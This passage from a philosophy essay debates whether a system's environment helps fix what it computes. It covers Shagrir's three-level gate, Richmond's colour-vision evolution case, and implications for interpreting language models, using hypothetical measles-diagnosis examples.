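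Another ambiguity remains even after we agree on how to read the voltages. Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* describes a gate with three voltage levels instead of two. Suppose a hospital uses one to decide whether to isolate patients who may have measles. One input shows how typical the rash is, and the other shows how confident the doctor sounds in her note.

| | Note low | Note medium | Note high |
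|---|---|---|---|
| **Rash low** | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Rash medium** | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| **Rash high** | Medium | Medium | High |

If the hospital isolates patients only when the output is high, medium counts as "no" and the gate computes AND. A second hospital might isolate patients when the output is medium or high, in which case medium counts as "yes" and the same gate computes OR.

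Suppose both inputs are high, so both hospitals isolate the patient. Without the rash, the output would have been medium, and only the second hospital would still have isolated her. On McCain's theory, both hospitals' decisions are based on the rash and the note, but only in the second hospital would either have been enough alone.

Shagrir accepts that the gate implements both functions wherever it is. But he thinks that it normally computes only one of them in a given context, and that the voltages can't determine which, since they fit both. In his view, the content of the gate's states determines which function it computes. If medium and high outputs both mean "isolate", the gate computes OR. Changing what the outputs mean makes no difference as long as medium and high still share a meaning.

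Piccinini (2008) argues in *Computation without Representation* that we can identify computational states by their functions, without mentioning content. He agrees with Shagrir that we must look outside the gate, but he would look at what its output does, such as making a robot arm move. Shagrir replies that these effects are ambiguous too. If a high output moves the arm a long way and a medium output moves it a short way, we still have to decide whether the short movement counts as moving. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2025) looks further into the environment for the relevant functions, again without appealing to content.

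### Describing the gate without choosing

In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst (2016) argues that the nine entries in the table completely describe the gate's computation, so we don't need to choose between AND and OR to identify it. He treats that choice as a separate question, which depends on how the gate is used.

Shagrir objects that scientists use functions like AND and OR to explain what a system achieves in the world, such as telling apples from oranges. Egan argues in *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness* that psychologists can describe such an ability in terms of the environment and still explain it by states they classify without mentioning the environment.

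Egan and Shagrir have also argued about a two-level gate connected to an arm with two touch sensors. In one arrangement in Shagrir's *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, a touched sensor sends a high voltage, and touching either sensor moves the arm. In the other, a touched sensor sends a low voltage, and the arm moves only if someone touches both. Shagrir says that OR explains the movement in the first case and AND in the second. Egan replies in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the gate's response to each voltage is internal to it, and that the arrangement of the sensors, though external, is a matter of causes, not content. She thinks that specifying how the gate responds to every voltage fully specifies its computation.

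On Dewhurst's view, a two-level gate and a three-level gate would perform different computations even if two hospitals used them to make exactly the same decisions. He admits that his argument might imply that no two physical systems ever perform the same computation, and suggests relying on experts to say which differences are relevant. Shagrir replies that if relevance can pick out a simpler function such as AND, Dewhurst has conceded Shagrir's point. The implication would be a serious problem for language models. Even a little extra training changes the weights, so a hospital could never say that a new version of its model diagnosed measles in the same way as the old one.

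The dispute is partly about the word "computation". Shagrir grants that both functions are present in any environment, and Dewhurst grants that context determines which one is of interest. Each can accept everything the other says about how the gate behaves.

### New cones and old wiring

In *Computational Externalism*, Richmond wants an argument that is based on real science and doesn't assume that computation requires content. His example is the evolution of colour vision. The human retina has three kinds of cone cell, S, M and L, which respond most strongly to short, medium and long wavelengths of light. One early step in seeing colour is to subtract M-cone activity from L-cone activity. Our distant primate ancestors had no L cones, so it would be odd to say that their retinas computed L − M.

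The circuits behind the cones apparently didn't have to change when a third kind of cone appeared. In 2009 Mancuso and colleagues used a virus to give adult male squirrel monkeys, which have two kinds of cone, the gene for a third. The monkeys gained a new dimension of colour vision as soon as enough of their cones were making the new pigment. Most researchers think this was too soon for the early circuits to have rewired, although Richmond accepts that the evidence isn't conclusive.

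Biologists have proposed two accounts of what the old circuits were doing, and on both, unchanged wiring performs a new computation once the new cones appear. On the first account, certain cells compare the cone at the centre of a patch of retina with the cones around it. This comparison originally detected differences in brightness, which helped the animal see shapes. Once the patch contained both M and L cones, the same wiring compared L with M. On the second account, the cells originally computed M − S, and the new cones split them into one group that computes M − (S + L) and another that computes L − (S + M).

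Richmond then looks for an internal change that could explain why the computation is new. Adding a kind of cone isn't enough, because the new cones might respond to almost the same light as the old ones, or connect only to a circuit that tracks day and night. Even distinctive cones with the right connections may not be enough, since many women have four or five kinds of cone connected to their colour vision but seem to perform the same computations as everyone else. A change in the pattern of activity isn't enough either, because closing one's eyes changes the pattern without making the computation new.

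He concludes that the environment helps determine which parts of a system's causal structure count as computational. After the mutation, the animals could use differences between the things around them that earlier animals couldn't, and a computational description is supposed to explain such abilities.

Richmond's argument is weakest in its reason for excluding the most obvious internal difference. The new animals can tell apart lights that the old ones couldn't, but Richmond says an internalist can't cite this ability because its definition mentions light in the environment. Yet salt is soluble because of its own structure, even though we define solubility by mentioning water. An animal's disposition to respond differently to two lights could be internal in the same way. Women whose extra cones add nothing to their colour vision would lack this additional disposition.

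The monkeys before and after treatment also aren't internal duplicates, since their cones differ. Richmond concedes that his case therefore can't refute the claim that duplicates always perform the same computation. He thinks that claim is of little use to scientists, who want to know whether they must study the environment to discover what a brain computes. He distinguishes two versions of externalism:

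- **Narrow Externalism:** a system's current environment helps to determine its computation.
- **Broad Externalism:** so does every other environment it might occupy, or every one that interests scientists.

Richmond finds the broad version more plausible, because scientists want one theory that predicts a system's responses to any stimulus rather than a new one for each setting. If no environment gets special weight, moving a system doesn't change its computation. Broad Externalism is therefore compatible with the determination claim, but it threatens the recoverability claim, because an investigator who knew only the system's internals wouldn't know which environments to consider.

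Richmond extends his conclusion to explainable AI, insofar as researchers there use "computation" as neuroscientists do. He thinks externalism would explain why networks are so hard to interpret even though we can see every weight. Researchers would have to study the data a model trained on and the data it will receive in use, because these help determine which of its internal structures count as computational. They couldn't conclude from a language model's vectors alone that it uses a model of the world.

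The advice is sensible, but other things could explain why networks are hard to interpret, such as their size and the way they spread information over many neurons. In the Othello experiment, interventions gave good evidence that the network used a certain state. Researchers needed to know the game to say that the state represented a board, but this concerns the state's content rather than whether the network used it.

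### Exact arithmetic and the algorithm behind it

Scientists who study a brain have to decide which of its many causal processes to treat as computation. In an artificial network, the weights are exact numbers and the additions and multiplications are the same wherever the network runs, so researchers can disagree only about which higher-level description to choose.

Richmond's simplest example is an organism with a sensor A for visible light, a sensor B for infrared, and an output cell that fires when its total input is above 0. At first the organism's cornea blocks all infrared, so B is never active, and Richmond describes the output as depending only on A. Then the organism evolves a cornea that lets infrared through, and the cell fires when A/2 − B is above 0. That formula was also true before the change, because when B is 0, A/2 is above 0 exactly when A is, so the new cornea only made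 the description in terms of A alone inadequate.

A filter outside a language model could have the same role as the cornea, and the models with and without the filter could then be exact duplicates. Suppose the score for measles is 2R + 3N − 4V − 1.5, where V is 1 if the prompt mentions a measles vaccination and 0 otherwise. One hospital includes vaccination records in its prompts, while another hospital's software deletes them for privacy. Both models receive the same prompt, with a rash, a note and no mention of a vaccination, and both compute a score of 3.5. According to Narrow Externalism, perhaps only the first hospital's model checks for vaccinations, because V is always 0 at the second.

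Adding a vaccination to either prompt would lower the score to −0.5 and reverse the diagnosis. On McCain's theory, V is therefore a cause in both models, unless we leave it off the second hospital's list of variables because it never changes there. It would still be natural to say that only the first model relied on the patient's having no record of vaccination, but this may be because the missing record is informative only at the first hospital. The models use V = 0 in the same way, even though it indicates different things at the two hospitals.

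### A rule that holds on some inputs

Two rules can also agree on every input that a network normally receives but differ on other inputs. For example, Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to check whether two pairs of inputs both match or both fail to match. Its formula implies that it answers "yes" exactly when the larger of the differences within the two pairs is at most 199 times the smaller. This gives the same answers as the matching rule as long as every input is 0 or 1.

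| First pair | Second pair | Differences | Matching rule | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | Yes | Yes |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 and 0 | No | No |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.01) | 1 and 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.004) | 1 and 0.004 | Yes | No |

Suppose one team trained this network on shapes, with 0 for a circle and 1 for a square. Another team trained a network on temperature readings, to answer "no" if one gap was more than 199 times the other, and happened to get the same weights. The answer in the last row would be wrong for the first network and right for the second. The first network might seem to check whether the pairs match, and the second to compare the sizes of two gaps.

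Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar choice about a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one input. A more complicated algorithm would describe the network perfectly, but the simple one might explain more, for instance if the larger system treats the exception as an error and tends to correct it. They also point out that we seem able to say that an intermediate state misrepresents something only if we can prefer an algorithm that the network follows imperfectly. We do this with ordinary machines when we say that an eight-digit calculator adds, even though it can't display the answer to 99,999,999 + 1.

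In interpretability research, Geiger and colleagues warn that an automatic search may find a variable that exists only on the narrow range of inputs used in the search. A researcher who tested the small network only on zeros and ones would find perfect evidence for the matching rule. She would discover the exception if she replaced a difference of 1 with one of 0.004. Both differences count as "doesn't match", so the rule predicts the same answer for both, but the network's answer can change.

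### Inferences picked out from outside

Given the inputs in the table's first row, both teams' networks do the same arithmetic and answer "yes". If the training inputs decide which algorithm each network follows, the first network based its answer on the conclusion that neither pair matched, and the second on the conclusion that the two gaps were similar in size. The determination claim would then be false of these intermediate reasons. Both answers would still depend on the four inputs in the same way, so the environment wouldn't change whether a model's diagnosis depended on the rash.

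An internalist can extend Egan's reply to Shagrir. A complete record covers a network's response to every possible input, including inputs it never received in training. So the record contains the matching rule, the rule about sizes, and the range over which each holds. Duplicates share all of this. We may use their surroundings to choose which rule to study, but the surroundings don't add a rule.

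The externalist can object that we can't tell from a list of candidate algorithms which inference the network made. One response is that a network follows only the rule that holds on every input. Which rule it follows then depends only on its internal computation, but this implies that the calculator doesn't add, and for a language model the only rule without exceptions may be as complicated as the weights.

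It seems better to treat the steps as relative to a range of inputs. Curtis-Trudel defends a similar view, on which a system has a unique computational identity once we fix a scheme for labelling its states. Relative to inputs of zeros and ones, the small network and its duplicate both inferred their answer from whether the pairs matched. We can keep the determination claim in this form, but we have to give up the idea that there is always a single correct list of the intermediate conclusions from which a model drew its answer. McCain's theory already requires something similar, since its results can change with the list of variables.

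The investigator could prove which rules the small network follows, because a few lines of algebra cover all its inputs. For the hospital's model, she would have to test rules on samples of prompts. She couldn't tell from the weights which prompts are normal, so the hospital would have to tell her what its doctors usually write and what its software removes.
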